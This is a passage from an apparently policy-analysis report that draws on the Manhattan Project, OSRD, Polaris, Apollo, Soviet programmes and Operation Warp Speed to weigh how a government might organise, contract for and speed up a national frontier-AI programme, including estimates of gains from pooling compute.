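DuPont also refused to stay in the weapons business. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it turned down a strong plea from the secretary of war to continue. General Electric took over Hanford the next year. Because the government owned the reactors, DuPont's departure did not threaten the country's supply of plutonium.

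Like any fixed fee, DuPont's one dollar gave it no financial reason to save money. The review committee had estimated about $100 million for the reactors and their auxiliary equipment. Time's *How to Make a Buck*, from around 1950, gives $350 million for Hanford, although the two figures may not cover the same buildings. Government auditors did check small sums. Groves recalled paying the dollar soon after the war, before the contract had run its full term, and said the auditors made DuPont return 33 cents. Time reported that the government had taken years to pay the dollar, so the two accounts conflict on the timing.

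A government could offer much of this contract to a frontier developer today. Protection from liability might be very attractive to a company whose model could cause damage that no insurer would cover. The patent terms would be much harder to repeat. DuPont gave up plutonium easily because it had nylon, paint and explosives to sell. OpenAI or Anthropic would be giving up its main product, and would probably want a much larger fee than the one dollar DuPont accepted.

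### The money, the workforce and two rooms in Washington

The project's $2.2 billion went on plants, towns and university research, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*. Monthly figures from another official history, which a reader posted below Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), add up to $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. The project had spent $1.91 billion of that by the end of 1945, nearly five times the $400 million that Bush had estimated for the whole programme in December 1942, although he warned that nobody could give even an approximate figure. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, and the most expensive fiscal year ended in June 1945. The Congressional Research Service's date of 1946 for the peak therefore does not fit these figures.

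The atomic bomb cost less than the B-29 bomber, which cost about $3 billion according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

Most of the money went into making the explosive material. The gaseous diffusion plant cost $512 million and Hanford $350 million, together about 45% of the spending to the end of 1945. The electromagnetic plant, another of the largest items, brings the share to well over half. Designing the bomb cost much less, which is one reason a command that was good at construction suited the job.

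Los Alamos also had a small share of the workforce. Wellerstein found that contractor employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand of those employees at most, or less than 2%. The peak excludes people who had already left or had not yet joined. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that they made about 485,000 of those before the war ended. His estimate assumes a steady rate of replacement, and either total may count some people twice.

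The project made half a million hirings, but even in wartime it could not force most of these people to stay, and many left. Construction crews at Hanford lost an average of 20% of their workers every month, and three resigned for every one the company dismissed. Some were ill, some had found other jobs, and others disliked the living or working conditions. Monthly turnover among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants was 6.6%.

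Groves directed the project from two rooms on the fifth floor of the New War Building in Washington, with "a few staff members", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Washington, DC*. The government's part in the project was larger than that office. The District's main office, which dealt with the contractors day to day, moved to Oak Ridge. Other Army engineers worked near the contractors they supervised, and by 1945 more than 5,000 guards and police patrolled Oak Ridge alone. A planner who copied only the Washington office would have nobody to check the bills or notice that two contractors' parts did not fit together.

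Like a contractor programme, the project had a small headquarters and many contractors. It was still a single project, because Groves kept control of four things that a contractor programme usually shares.

Groves had authority over the whole project. He could decide between rival designs, and in late 1943 he agreed to strip a factory that was making one kind of diffusion barrier and refit it for another. He controlled priority, so a contractor got steel or machinists because he had asked for them. The government owned the main plants, and no contractor could sell the product elsewhere or hold back the equipment in a dispute. Groves also controlled information. The project's counterintelligence officers reported to him instead of through the Army's usual intelligence chain, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most workers knew only their own task.

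An AI programme could centralise some functions and not others. A government might give AI data centres first claim on electrical transformers without owning the data centres, or own a data centre and let several developers use it. The Manhattan Project needed state ownership partly because plutonium had no private market, whereas frontier AI has a large one.

### The German and Soviet projects

Germany had begun organised work in 1939, and in December 1942 Bush thought it might be as much as a year ahead, though he admitted that he had almost no real information. Early that year the German army had decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war, and had handed most of the research to a civilian council. Several groups carried on. Werner Heisenberg's group in Berlin and Leipzig competed with Kurt Diebner's, outside Berlin, for the same small stocks of uranium and heavy water,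 and the officials nominally in charge did not merge them. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later recalled being taken aback by how little the physicists asked for when he offered support in the summer of 1942. Allied sabotage and bombing then cut off the heavy water from Norway. The Germans never ran a self-sustaining reactor or started building the factories that a bomb required.

The Soviet Union had a small wartime laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, but it made the bomb a national priority only after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 Stalin put the work under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. Under the committee, a new state directorate ran the mines, plants and laboratories without private contractors. Beria had the same kind of authority as Groves and much more power over people, since prisoners did much of the building. Wellerstein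 cites an estimate of 600,000 workers, a share of the population close to that of the American project. Spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the device the Soviet Union exploded in August 1949 closely copied it.

Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence against dividing the work among several groups, because German disunity was largely a result of an earlier decision. The army had judged that a bomb would come too late, so nobody had a reason to appoint a single commander like Groves. If Berlin had appointed one in 1942 with the same few million marks, the research would have been better organised, but Germany would still not have built a bomb. He would have needed uranium, power and tens of thousands of builders, at a time when the war in the east was consuming all three.

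The Soviet case more clearly distinguishes the effect of command from that of industry. Beria had a strong organisation and a working design obtained through spying, and he knew that a bomb was possible. He still needed four years, while the Americans took about three from the Army's takeover to their first test. Much of the difference came from work that spying could not do, such as finding uranium when the country had little available and building reactors after a ruinous war.

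In Britain, the fourth case, better organisation would not have made up for the lack of factories. British scientists had believed in the bomb early and had their own design for a diffusion plant. Yet Bush reported in 1942 that the British would not build the plant at full scale even if their test model worked, partly because they were short of men and materials and partly because they now relied on the Americans.

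The best evidence that organisation mattered comes from the United States in the summer of 1942. The president had already approved the project, and the scientists and industry were in place, but nobody had bought the site and the project's priority rating was too low. A single commander solved both problems in days. This probably saved months, which mattered because the project finished only weeks before the war ended. Organisation cannot explain why the United States had the spare industrial capacity to build three huge plants at once.

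Industrial capacity and an early decision to commit it seem to explain more of the outcome than the form of command does, though four cases from a single decade are limited evidence.

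## Setting up a programme run through contractors: wartime research, Polaris and Apollo

When the Army took over the atomic bomb, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) kept most of America's other wartime research, including radar, rockets and drugs for malaria. At its peak it had 850 full-time paid employees and 1,500 people in all. By mid-1946 it had spent more than $536 million, about a quarter of what the bomb cost, on more than 2,500 contracts. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) argues that people who call for a new Manhattan Project often have a problem more like OSRD's, with many goals and users.

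### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

OSRD grew out of a committee that Vannevar Bush proposed to President Roosevelt in June 1940. The committee began with eight members and no other staff. At its first meeting, on 2 July, it decided to pay outsiders for research instead of opening its own laboratories. This was radical because the federal government had paid for very little outside research except in agriculture.

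The committee first surveyed the universities to learn what equipment, staff and research each had. Small groups of civilian specialists then met military officers, agreed on a problem and drafted a proposal, including a likely contractor, cost and duration. The committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision. A review could take as little as a week, and contractors usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract.

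Each OSRD contract specified a problem and a due date for the final report, but left the method to the researchers. Contracts typically ran for about six months, on the informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. The staff could therefore end a weak project by letting its contract lapse. Much of this account comes from people who worked for OSRD, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of them had policies of their own to promote.

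OSRD chose contractors for speed and quality, and preferred those that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment. As a result, the money was heavily concentrated. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received 23.1% and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) 16.6%. The ten largest university contractors together received 61.5%, and the ten largest firms 12.5%.

The presidents of MIT and Harvard and a Caltech physicist sat on the committee, and their three universities received 46% of the money. These universities were also obvious places to send radar and rocket work, so the figure doesn't prove favouritism. But a central staff of leading experts will often come from the organisations it pays. An AI programme that borrowed its staff from OpenAI or Google would need a rule about who may vote on which contract.

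OSRD concentrated work on some problems more than others. The parts of a radar set affect one another, so OSRD put most of the radar work in MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which grew to nearly 4,000 people. When the laboratory seemed to be getting too large, the committee considered dividing the work among other universities, but decided this would be less efficient. The search for malaria drugs was easier to divide, and firms and universities across the country tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. By the same reasoning, one organisation should train a frontier model, while dozens could test it for dangerous abilities or collect scientific data.

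Several firms refused to sign the committee's first contract because its patent clause let the government decide who would own any invention. The committee was asking companies to lend their best researchers, at cost, for work close to their own business. Under the clause, a company might lose the right to use its own invention and then see the government license it to a competitor.

After long negotiations the committee offered a second clause, which let the contractor patent its inventions and gave the government a permanent free licence to use them for defence. The committee had wanted a licence for all government purposes but failed to get it. It kept the original clause for medicine and for projects in which the state had paid for much of the laboratory, such as radar at MIT. Contractors working on uranium started with the second clause and had to switch to the original one when a bomb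 began to look possible.

A frontier developer would probably prefer the second clause to DuPont's contract, which gave all the patents to the government. Under the second clause, the developer would keep its model and the armed forces could use it without paying a licence fee, but a health department would have to buy it.

OSRD had more trouble getting its inventions into use. The radar researchers expected manufacturers to copy a working model, but few companies had experience with radar, and those that did were busy with other war orders. Eventually the manufacturers sent engineers to MIT to learn about each device, draw up the plans and build prototypes before setting up a production line. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, about 19 times the value of OSRD's radar contracts. A programme that pays only for research needs a buyer with a far larger budget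 to get its inventions into use.

### Polaris and its planning charts

Polaris had one customer and one product, a missile that a submerged submarine could fire more than a thousand miles. The Navy's Special Projects Office, under Admiral William Raborn, developed it and brought it into service between 1955 and 1960, according to Pryce (2011), in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*.

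The Navy had separate bureaus for ships, aircraft and weapons, and more than one of them wanted the missile. Its leaders instead gave it to a new office with its own budget and let Raborn report directly to them. In a letter, the chief of naval operations, Arleigh Burke, promised Raborn people and money and told other officers to help him. Raborn could choose his main contractors with little of the usual competitive bidding.

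His office started with a few dozen officers and civilians and grew to a few hundred. Management textbooks often credit it with coordinating some 250 main contractors and 9,000 subcontractors. The full force of 41 submarines and their missiles cost on the order of $10 billion. The office's technical branches dealt directly with Lockheed, which built the missile, and with the makers of the guidance, launcher and navigation equipment. The office itself decided how these parts fitted together, instead of putting one firm in charge of the whole weapon.

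The office became famous for a planning method called PERT (programme evaluation and review technique). Contractors gave a best, a likely and a worst estimate of the time each task would take. The method averaged the three, giving the likely estimate four times the weight of each of the others, so a task that would probably take 6 weeks, but might take 4 or 14, went into the plan as 7 weeks. A computer then found the chain of tasks that would decide the finishing date.

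Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, studied how the missile's supporters protected it from political threats, and concluded that PERT was part of that protection. Many of the engineers made little use of the PERT charts, but the charts helped persuade Congress, the Pentagon and the rest of the Navy that the Polaris office was managed well enough to leave alone. Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, returned to Sapolsky's work because it shows how people use planning techniques in practice.

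Polaris probably benefited from being left alone, because its engineers were competent. But the planning charts that helped keep outsiders from interfering could also have protected a failing programme. Anyone shown an impressive planning system for a national AI programme should also ask for the latest test results.

### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Air Force's missiles

The Air Force hired a private company to do for its long-range missiles much of what Raborn's office did for Polaris. The Air Force normally put a prime contractor in charge of developing a new weapon and directing the other firms. Convair, an aircraft company that had worked on the Atlas intercontinental missile since 1946, would have been the prime contractor for it.

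General Bernard Schriever, who took charge of the programme in August 1954, thought Convair was keeping work for itself in areas where it had little experience, such as guidance and electronics. He also thought the Air Force lacked the expertise to direct the work. He gave the job of systems integrator to Ramo-Wooldridge, a new company founded by two former managers at Hughes Aircraft. Johnson explains in *The Secret of Apollo* that the company could hire scientists without following civil service rules. It was also easier to direct than Convair, because it had few other contracts and no factory.

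Ramo-Wooldridge soon showed the value of a good integrator. Working with government and other scientists, it found that a blunter nose cone would weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. The missile could therefore weigh 240,000 pounds instead of 460,000 and would need three engines instead of five.

The arrangement also created conflicts of interest. Ramo-Wooldridge had handled the paperwork and daily work of the committee that recommended putting such a group of scientists in charge. It then placed small contracts with possible suppliers to learn what they could do, and advised the boards that chose among them. Johnson thinks this may have been illegal, because only government officials were supposed to control the choice of supplier.

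Aircraft companies complained that the Air Force was creating a powerful competitor that knew their secrets, and Johnson says they were right. In February 1955 the Air Force banned Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware for any intercontinental missile programme it advised. The company could still manufacture other things, and in 1958 it merged with a parts maker to form the company later known as TRW, which became a major builder of spacecraft. After criticism in Congress, the Air Force helped set up the non-profit Aerospace Corporation in 1960 to take over much of the advisory work.

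Ramo-Wooldridge could issue binding technical orders to the other contractors, but its engineers preferred to persuade them in meetings. The Air Force had too few contracting officers to attend all these meetings, and many design changes went unrecorded. The officers discovered these changes when they came to negotiate the contracts. By then the overruns were larger than any existing or planned budget could cover. A committee investigated in 1956, and it took more than six months to agree on new procedures.

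A frontier developer hired to integrate a national AI programme would learn its competitors' plans in much the same way. A ban on selling models would solve the problem, but no leading developer would accept it. A government office or a non-profit company would take longer to staff but would have no product to protect.

### Apollo

The Atlas failed many of its early tests, and the Air Force responded with stricter controls on design, testing and cost. Johnson calls the result systems management. NASA brought these methods to Apollo by hiring people who had used them. George Mueller, who took over its human spaceflight programme in 1963, came from the company that had succeeded Ramo-Wooldridge as the Air Force's missile adviser. He brought in General Samuel Phillips, who had run the Air Force's Minuteman missile programme.

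Johnson cautiously repeats the usual estimate that Apollo's workforce was 300,000 people at 20,000 contractors and 200 universities. NASA's own staff, for all its programmes, grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to about 36,000 in 1966. The 1966 figure is roughly one government employee for every eight people working for contractors, so a central staff that is small relative to its programme can still be very large.

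*Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982) attributes the growth of government contracting after the war partly to demand for special skills in managing and integrating complex weapons. Using contractors also made it easier to shrink the workforce. According to the NASA history *Moonport*, members of Congress asked an official at the Florida launch centre why he had not used government employees. He replied that Apollo's workforce had risen quickly to 300,000 and then fallen to 153,000 in 18 months, and that the civil service could not have absorbed that change.

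NASA divided the vehicle among several prime contractors. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American Aviation the second stage and the capsule, and Douglas the third stage. Grumman built the lander. NASA integrated the parts itself, with help from contractors. Its centre in Huntsville, Alabama, was responsible for the rocket, its Houston centre for the spacecraft and its Florida centre for the launch.

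Committees with members from each organisation agreed on how the stages, spacecraft and launch site would connect, and engineers recorded the details in interface control documents. A contractor that wanted to change its part had to explain how the change would affect the design, cost and schedule. NASA could then refuse a change that helped one contractor but caused problems for others.

NASA's engineers needed to know enough to make that decision. Before the war, Colonel Donald Putt and five other officers had managed six bomber projects with a few secretaries and some borrowed engineers. A staff that small was enough for fixed-price contracts, but Apollo's main contracts were cost-plus. According to *The Program Management Concept*, staff could oversee contractors only if they had "professional competence on a par" with the contractors' own. Many NASA engineers still disliked planning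 and supervising work they would rather have done themselves.

Wernher von Braun, who directed the Huntsville centre, wanted his engineers to have "dirty hands", and *Managing Saturn* describes the strong laboratories and workshops he kept there for that purpose. The centre built the first few Saturn V first stages itself before Boeing took over production, so its engineers knew from experience how long a job should take and what usually went wrong. A study of NASA by the National Academy of Public Administration also lists in-house competence among the reasons for the agency's effective leadership. That competence did not guarantee success, however. NASA had already criticised North American's work before a fire in one of the company's capsules killed three astronauts in 1967.

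An AI programme could follow von Braun's example by having its staff train modest models of their own. An official who has never trained a model will struggle to judge a developer's claim that a safety test needs three more months or another $200 million of compute.

The three programmes had very different central staffs, and each found its own way to make the parts fit:

| Programme | Central staff | Outside organisations | Cost | Systems integrator |
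|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | 850 paid, 1,500 in all | Universities and firms under more than 2,500 contracts | $536 million | A lead laboratory for some problems, such as MIT for radar |
| Polaris | A few hundred | About 250 main contractors and 9,000 subcontractors, by the usual account | On the order of $10 billion, with the submarines | The Special Projects Office |
| Apollo | About 36,000, for all of NASA | Reputedly 20,000 contractors and 200 universities | More than $19 billion | NASA |

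### The Soviet Moon programme

The United States landed people on the Moon before the Soviet Union did, although the Soviet state owned every factory and employed every engineer. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Congress had held hearings on why the United States had fallen behind. Americans heard then that an authoritarian state might focus its efforts better than a free society, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Look at the US Space Effort* recounts.

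Soviet rockets came from design bureaus, each led by a powerful chief designer with his own allies in the party and the armed forces. Sergei Korolev wanted to reach the Moon with a giant rocket called the N1. Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, disagreed with him about fuels and would not build the engines Korolev wanted, so Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's rocket engines were fairly small, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them.

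A third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, had his own rocket and the support of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In August 1964 the government approved two programmes instead of choosing one, with Korolev to land a man on the Moon and Chelomei to send one around it. Later the government transferred part of Chelomei's task to Korolev's bureau, but Chelomei kept promoting a rival rocket for the landing. From 1965 a single ministry was nominally in charge of the bureaus, but the chief designers could still appeal to higher authorities.

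The Soviet Union never built a stand to test the N1's complete first stage, so all 30 engines first fired together on the first flight, in February 1969. That flight and the three that followed all failed. On the second, 17 days before the first Apollo landing, the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The government stopped the programme in 1974.

Divided command was only one cause of the Soviet failure to land on the Moon. The Soviet government committed to a landing three years after President Kennedy did and spent much less, and Korolev died in 1966. But the limited budget made it more damaging to run two lunar programmes and quarrel over engines. Someone with Groves's authority could have ordered Glushko to build the engines, or given the whole job to one designer. Only the party's leaders had that authority, and they did not use it consistently. A government that nationalised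 several AI developers and left each with its own chief and political supporters could end up in the same position.

### Signs that a contractor programme is failing

One early sign of trouble is a central staff that does not understand its contractors' technical reports. Its members approve whatever they receive, and they learn about problems from the bills, as the Air Force's contracting officers did in 1956. A planner can check for this by picking a recent report and asking the official responsible which claims he or she doubts, and why. If nobody on the staff can answer, the programme should hire people who can before it signs another cost-plus contract.

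Mismatched parts are easier to see, but they usually show up late. In the 1960s several European governments tried to build a rocket, Europa, through a joint organisation called ELDO. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, while Italy built the test satellite. When the Germans and Italians first tried to join their sections, the connecting rings had different diameters. Every flight that involved more than one stage failed, and Johnson attributes all but one of these failures to problems where the parts met.

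ELDO's central staff could not have prevented this, because it could neither sign contracts nor direct the engineering. Member states also restricted its access to the data it needed to put the rocket together. An AI programme should therefore connect its chips, training software and safety tests on a small scale in its first months, while changes are still easy to make. Every contract should also give the programme the right to see technical data.

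Europa also spread its money to please the countries that funded it. Each country wanted work for its own industry, so the organisation divided the rocket by national share. In the United States, members of Congress apply the same pressure to win work for their districts. They have good reason to, since Gross and Sampat found in *America, Jump-Started* that OSRD's spending helped create lasting clusters of technology companies. OSRD's leaders expected criticism for sending so much money to a few places, but did it anyway because the war was urgent.

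Apollo's leaders made more concessions to politics. NASA put its spacecraft centre in Houston, the home city of the congressman who chaired the subcommittee controlling NASA's budget. The programme survived such choices because NASA could still tell every contractor what to build and reject work that did not fit. A planner who has to spread an AI programme across many districts can distribute work that can be done separately, such as collecting data or testing finished models, and keep the training of any one model in a single organisation.

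## Planning for speed

A government can try to shorten its schedule by funding several approaches to the same problem at once, starting to build before the design is final, or pooling several organisations' computing power for one model. Each has drawbacks, so the planner has to decide how much to give up to save a month.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile programme, insisted at a meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest way to develop a weapon was also the cheapest, as Scherer recalls in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). Scherer thinks this is true of slow projects, where overheads keep adding up. But once a project is moving briskly, each further month saved costs more than the last.

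### Parallel approaches

Parallel approaches are several methods or teams funded at once for the same goal because nobody knows which will succeed. The economist Richard Nelson studied them at RAND for the Air Force. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found the case for them clearest when the technical advance is large, the best option is very uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

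In a 1961 article, which Scherer retells, Nelson gave the example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. When the Air Force builds several prototypes, it finishes a good one if the tests reveal any.

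With a single prototype, the expected cost is $10 million + (0.4 × $50 million) + (0.6 × $100 million), or $90 million. With two, the chance that both designs are poor falls to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The expected cost drops to $88 million even though the Air Force has paid for an extra prototype, and the aircraft arrives seven months sooner. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month is worth $1 million |
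|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

Building three prototypes at once is best if the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month. Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option, building prototypes one after another and dropping each poor design. Trying up to three in turn costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. On these figures, it is better than building two at once only if saving a month is worth less than about $500,000.

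In AI, a small training run can serve as the prototype. Testing an idea on a small model costs a tiny fraction of what the largest run costs, so a programme can afford to test many ideas this way and should fund very few large runs. Small runs do not help with faults that appear only at full size, because testing each approach then costs nearly as much as training the finished model.

A programme can also combine the two methods by funding approaches in batches. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for a case where each trial has only a 1% chance of success, but a success earns 25 times the cost of a trial every year. If all trials must run in the first year, the best plan has 108 trials and a 66% chance of success. With two yearly rounds, it has up to 174 trials and an 83% chance, but the expected time rises from 1 year to 1.42 years. A third or fourth round adds little profit. A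 planner with a deadline could therefore fund one broad batch and keep money for a second. South Korea's AI contest instead eliminates teams as it goes.

### Approaches that fail together

All these calculations assume that one approach can fail without affecting the others. If each approach has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 66% with three approaches and 83% with five.

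Now suppose that half the time a shared flaw makes every approach fail, and that otherwise each has a 60% chance of success. A single approach still succeeds 30% of the time, but the chance that at least one succeeds rises to only 47% with three approaches and 49% with five. It can never exceed 50%, however many approaches there are. Going from three to five adds about 17 percentage points when the approaches are independent and less than 3 when they might share a flaw.

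A single organisation is especially likely to make bets that fail together because, as Scherer notes, it may favour certain broad technical approaches. Paying several firms does not guarantee variety either. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), an opinion article by the economist Sebastien Laye in the Washington Examiner, claims that nearly all the leading AI research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. If those teams also share a mistaken belief about how to train models, five contracts may be little more useful than one. For any two approaches, the central staff should ask what single discovery would rule out both.

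The Manhattan Project did well by this test. In May 1942 the government was supporting five routes to bomb material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. Three separated uranium, using centrifuges, gaseous diffusion through porous barriers, or magnets, and two made plutonium in different kinds of reactor. Scherer reports that the routes' ranking by apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, but eleven months later the government cancelled the centrifuge plant because the method had proved intractable.

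A faulty diffusion barrier could not stop the magnets from separating uranium, and problems with the barrier or the magnets did not affect the plutonium reactors. The routes could also be combined, and the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb went through both gaseous diffusion and magnetic separation. The project had two bomb designs, one that fired a piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel and one that used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. In 1944 measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors would not work in a gun. If the project had backed only plutonium and the gun design, it would have had no bomb in 1945.

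Pursuing several routes at once cost far more than planned. The gaseous diffusion plant alone cost about five times the estimate for each route. The spending was worthwhile if it shortened the war, but a programme with a less urgent goal might have dropped one or two routes and accepted finishing later.

### Concurrency

Concurrency means starting a later stage of a project before an earlier one is finished, such as building a factory before its design is complete. The Manhattan Project did this at Hanford and with the gaseous diffusion plant, which its leaders ordered about a year before Groves decided which barrier to make for it.

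A planner can estimate the cost of each month saved by building a factory before trials of its product are finished. Suppose the factory costs $2 billion and has no other use, and the trials take 12 months and have a 40% chance of success. If the government builds during the trials, it has a 60% chance of wasting $2 billion, an expected loss of $1.2 billion, and a 40% chance of saving 12 months, an expected saving of 4.8 months. Each month saved therefore costs about $250 million. If the government could sell the factory for half its price after a failure, the cost would fall to $125 million a month.

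Data centres are good candidates for an early start because they have resale value. If the model planned for a data centre fails, other models can use the chips. A factory designed for one company's product can't be reused this way, and neither can the product once it has been made.

Starting early is also different from skipping a test. NASA fired the complete first stage of the Saturn V on the ground before flying it, while the Soviet Union skipped that test with the N1.

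### Operation Warp Speed

The United States used both parallel approaches and concurrency to get Covid-19 vaccines. On 15 May 2020 the government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its defence and health departments. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. A vaccine typically takes about 10 years or longer to develop, according to *COVID-19 Federal Efforts Accelerate Vaccine and Therapeutic Development* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

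Warp Speed supported six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that only one of the three, which uses purified pieces of viral protein, had already produced a licensed vaccine. The other two give the body's cells genetic instructions for making the protein, either in a harmless virus or as messenger RNA (mRNA). Officials chose vaccines that had promising early data, could enter large trials between July and November 2020, and could be manufactured in quantities of more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

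Companies started large-scale manufacturing while the trials were running. Some combined phases of the human trials or ran certain animal studies alongside them. But every company collected safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting a large trial. Most of the added risk was therefore financial. An AI programme could likewise build the data centre for a model's users while safety tests continue, but release the model only after it has passed.

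The US government paid for COVID-19 vaccines before knowing whether they were safe or effective, which the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) calls "at-risk" investment. By November 2020 it had made awards worth an estimated $12.8 billion for development work and an initial 600 million doses, but had not yet authorised any of the vaccines. The contracts included payment and termination terms to limit the loss if a vaccine failed, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

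Pfizer took no federal money for development but agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. The other five companies accepted development money and let officials into their factories. Officials told GAO that this gave them a view of production that they did not have at Pfizer. An AI programme must also choose between funding development and promising to buy a finished system. If it promises to buy, the developer bears more of the risk, but the central staff may know little about the work until the end.

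The government authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Each was about 95% effective in trials. Both used mRNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. Neither of the protein vaccines had been authorised by late March 2021, and one of them, from Sanofi and GSK, was still in mid-stage trials. If the government had backed only the proven protein technology, it would have had no vaccine to distribute that winter.

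Production was slower than the trials. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a fifth of the 300 million. Production then rose quickly, and the government had distributed 180.6 million doses by 27 March. By February 2022 it had committed about $29 billion to seven vaccine makers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

The worst waste was at a Baltimore factory owned by Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer. Nearly 400 million vaccine doses, more than Warp Speed's original target, were destroyed because the company failed to meet quality standards, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Committees’ Report on Emergent BioSolutions Uncovers Extensive Vaccine Manufacturing Failures* (2022). The Hill's *Almost 400M COVID vaccine doses destroyed at Emergent BioSolutions facility* reports that about 240 million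 of them were lost in late 2020 and early 2021.

In July 2020, staff at AstraZeneca, one of Emergent's customers, were already worried that the factory was about to start commercial production although government inspectors thought it unprepared. In November a consultant warned that the work broke manufacturing rules. Shortly before a later inspection, Emergent's staff removed tags marking suspect batches. The committee's Democratic majority, which published these findings, had a political motive because the contract came from the Trump administration, but the findings quote the companies' own messages.

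Emergent made vaccine for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, so a manufacturing problem at one company could delay two of the six vaccines, even if both worked. Pfizer used its own factories and Moderna used other contractors. A planner who pays several AI developers should likewise check whether they all depend on the same data centre, chip supplier or power line.

Laye wants an AI programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, in which the government would set definitions and tests, coordinate compute, protect the laboratories and fund some ambitious research. His goal is an automated researcher that makes ten years' progress in one, and he was certain that the right coordination could achieve it within a year. The vaccine programme gives little support for that confidence, because it started with a known virus, an identified target on the virus's surface and an established way to test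 the product. A government could still use the same purchasing method for a narrower AI product if it could specify in advance what the product must do.

### Pooling compute

Both forms of organisation can use parallel approaches and concurrency. Pooling compute comes closest to requiring a single project, because someone has to take chips away from rival developers and assign them to one model.

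The head start from pooling compute depends on how fast compute is growing anyway. If pooling multiplies the largest developer's compute by *m*, and that compute would otherwise grow by a factor of *g* each year, the head start is ln *m* / ln *g* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With four equal developers and fivefold yearly growth, merging multiplies the largest developer's compute by four and gains ln 4 / ln 5 years, or about 10 months. If the largest developer already holds 40% of the total, merging multiplies its compute by only 2.5 and gains about 7 months.

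Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, expects the leading company's total compute to grow 3.4-fold a year until December 2027. Slower growth makes pooling more valuable, because the merged project gets something that would have taken longer to build:

| Yearly growth in compute | Gain from merging four equal developers | Gain if the largest already holds 40% |
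|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 14 months | 9 months |
| 4-fold | 12 months | 8 months |
| 5-fold | 10 months | 7 months |

Berg and Ho reached a similar answer in July 2025. They estimated that consolidation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring its growth forward by about a year. The gain may be smaller for the companies most likely to merge. By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 2.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, equal to about 7 months of growth at a fivefold annual rate.

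Even that assumes the project can use every chip. Many are needed to answer customers' questions, so the government would have to shut down popular services or do without those chips. Google's chips also need different software from Nvidia's, and the machines are spread across many locations.

Berg and Ho's estimate was much larger for a project with new money as well as pooled chips. They calculated that it could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. One calculation assumed that the project would spend $244 billion a year for three years on chips and running costs. Another projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project could take over most of the American stock, equivalent to 27 million H100 chips.

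The date now looks out of reach, because no such project has started and little more than a year remains. Private companies have provided part of the money without one. Berg and Ho also warned that a jump of this size requires experiments and trial runs that cannot all happen at once. They suggest this may be why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might lead to a national project but also cut off its supply of chips.

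The planner has to weigh the gain in compute against the time it takes to merge. The government must negotiate with the owners, clear the staff for secret work and combine software that separate teams have built over years. If this takes six months during which little gets done, a seven-month gain shrinks to one month. Secrecy can also slow the work after the merger.

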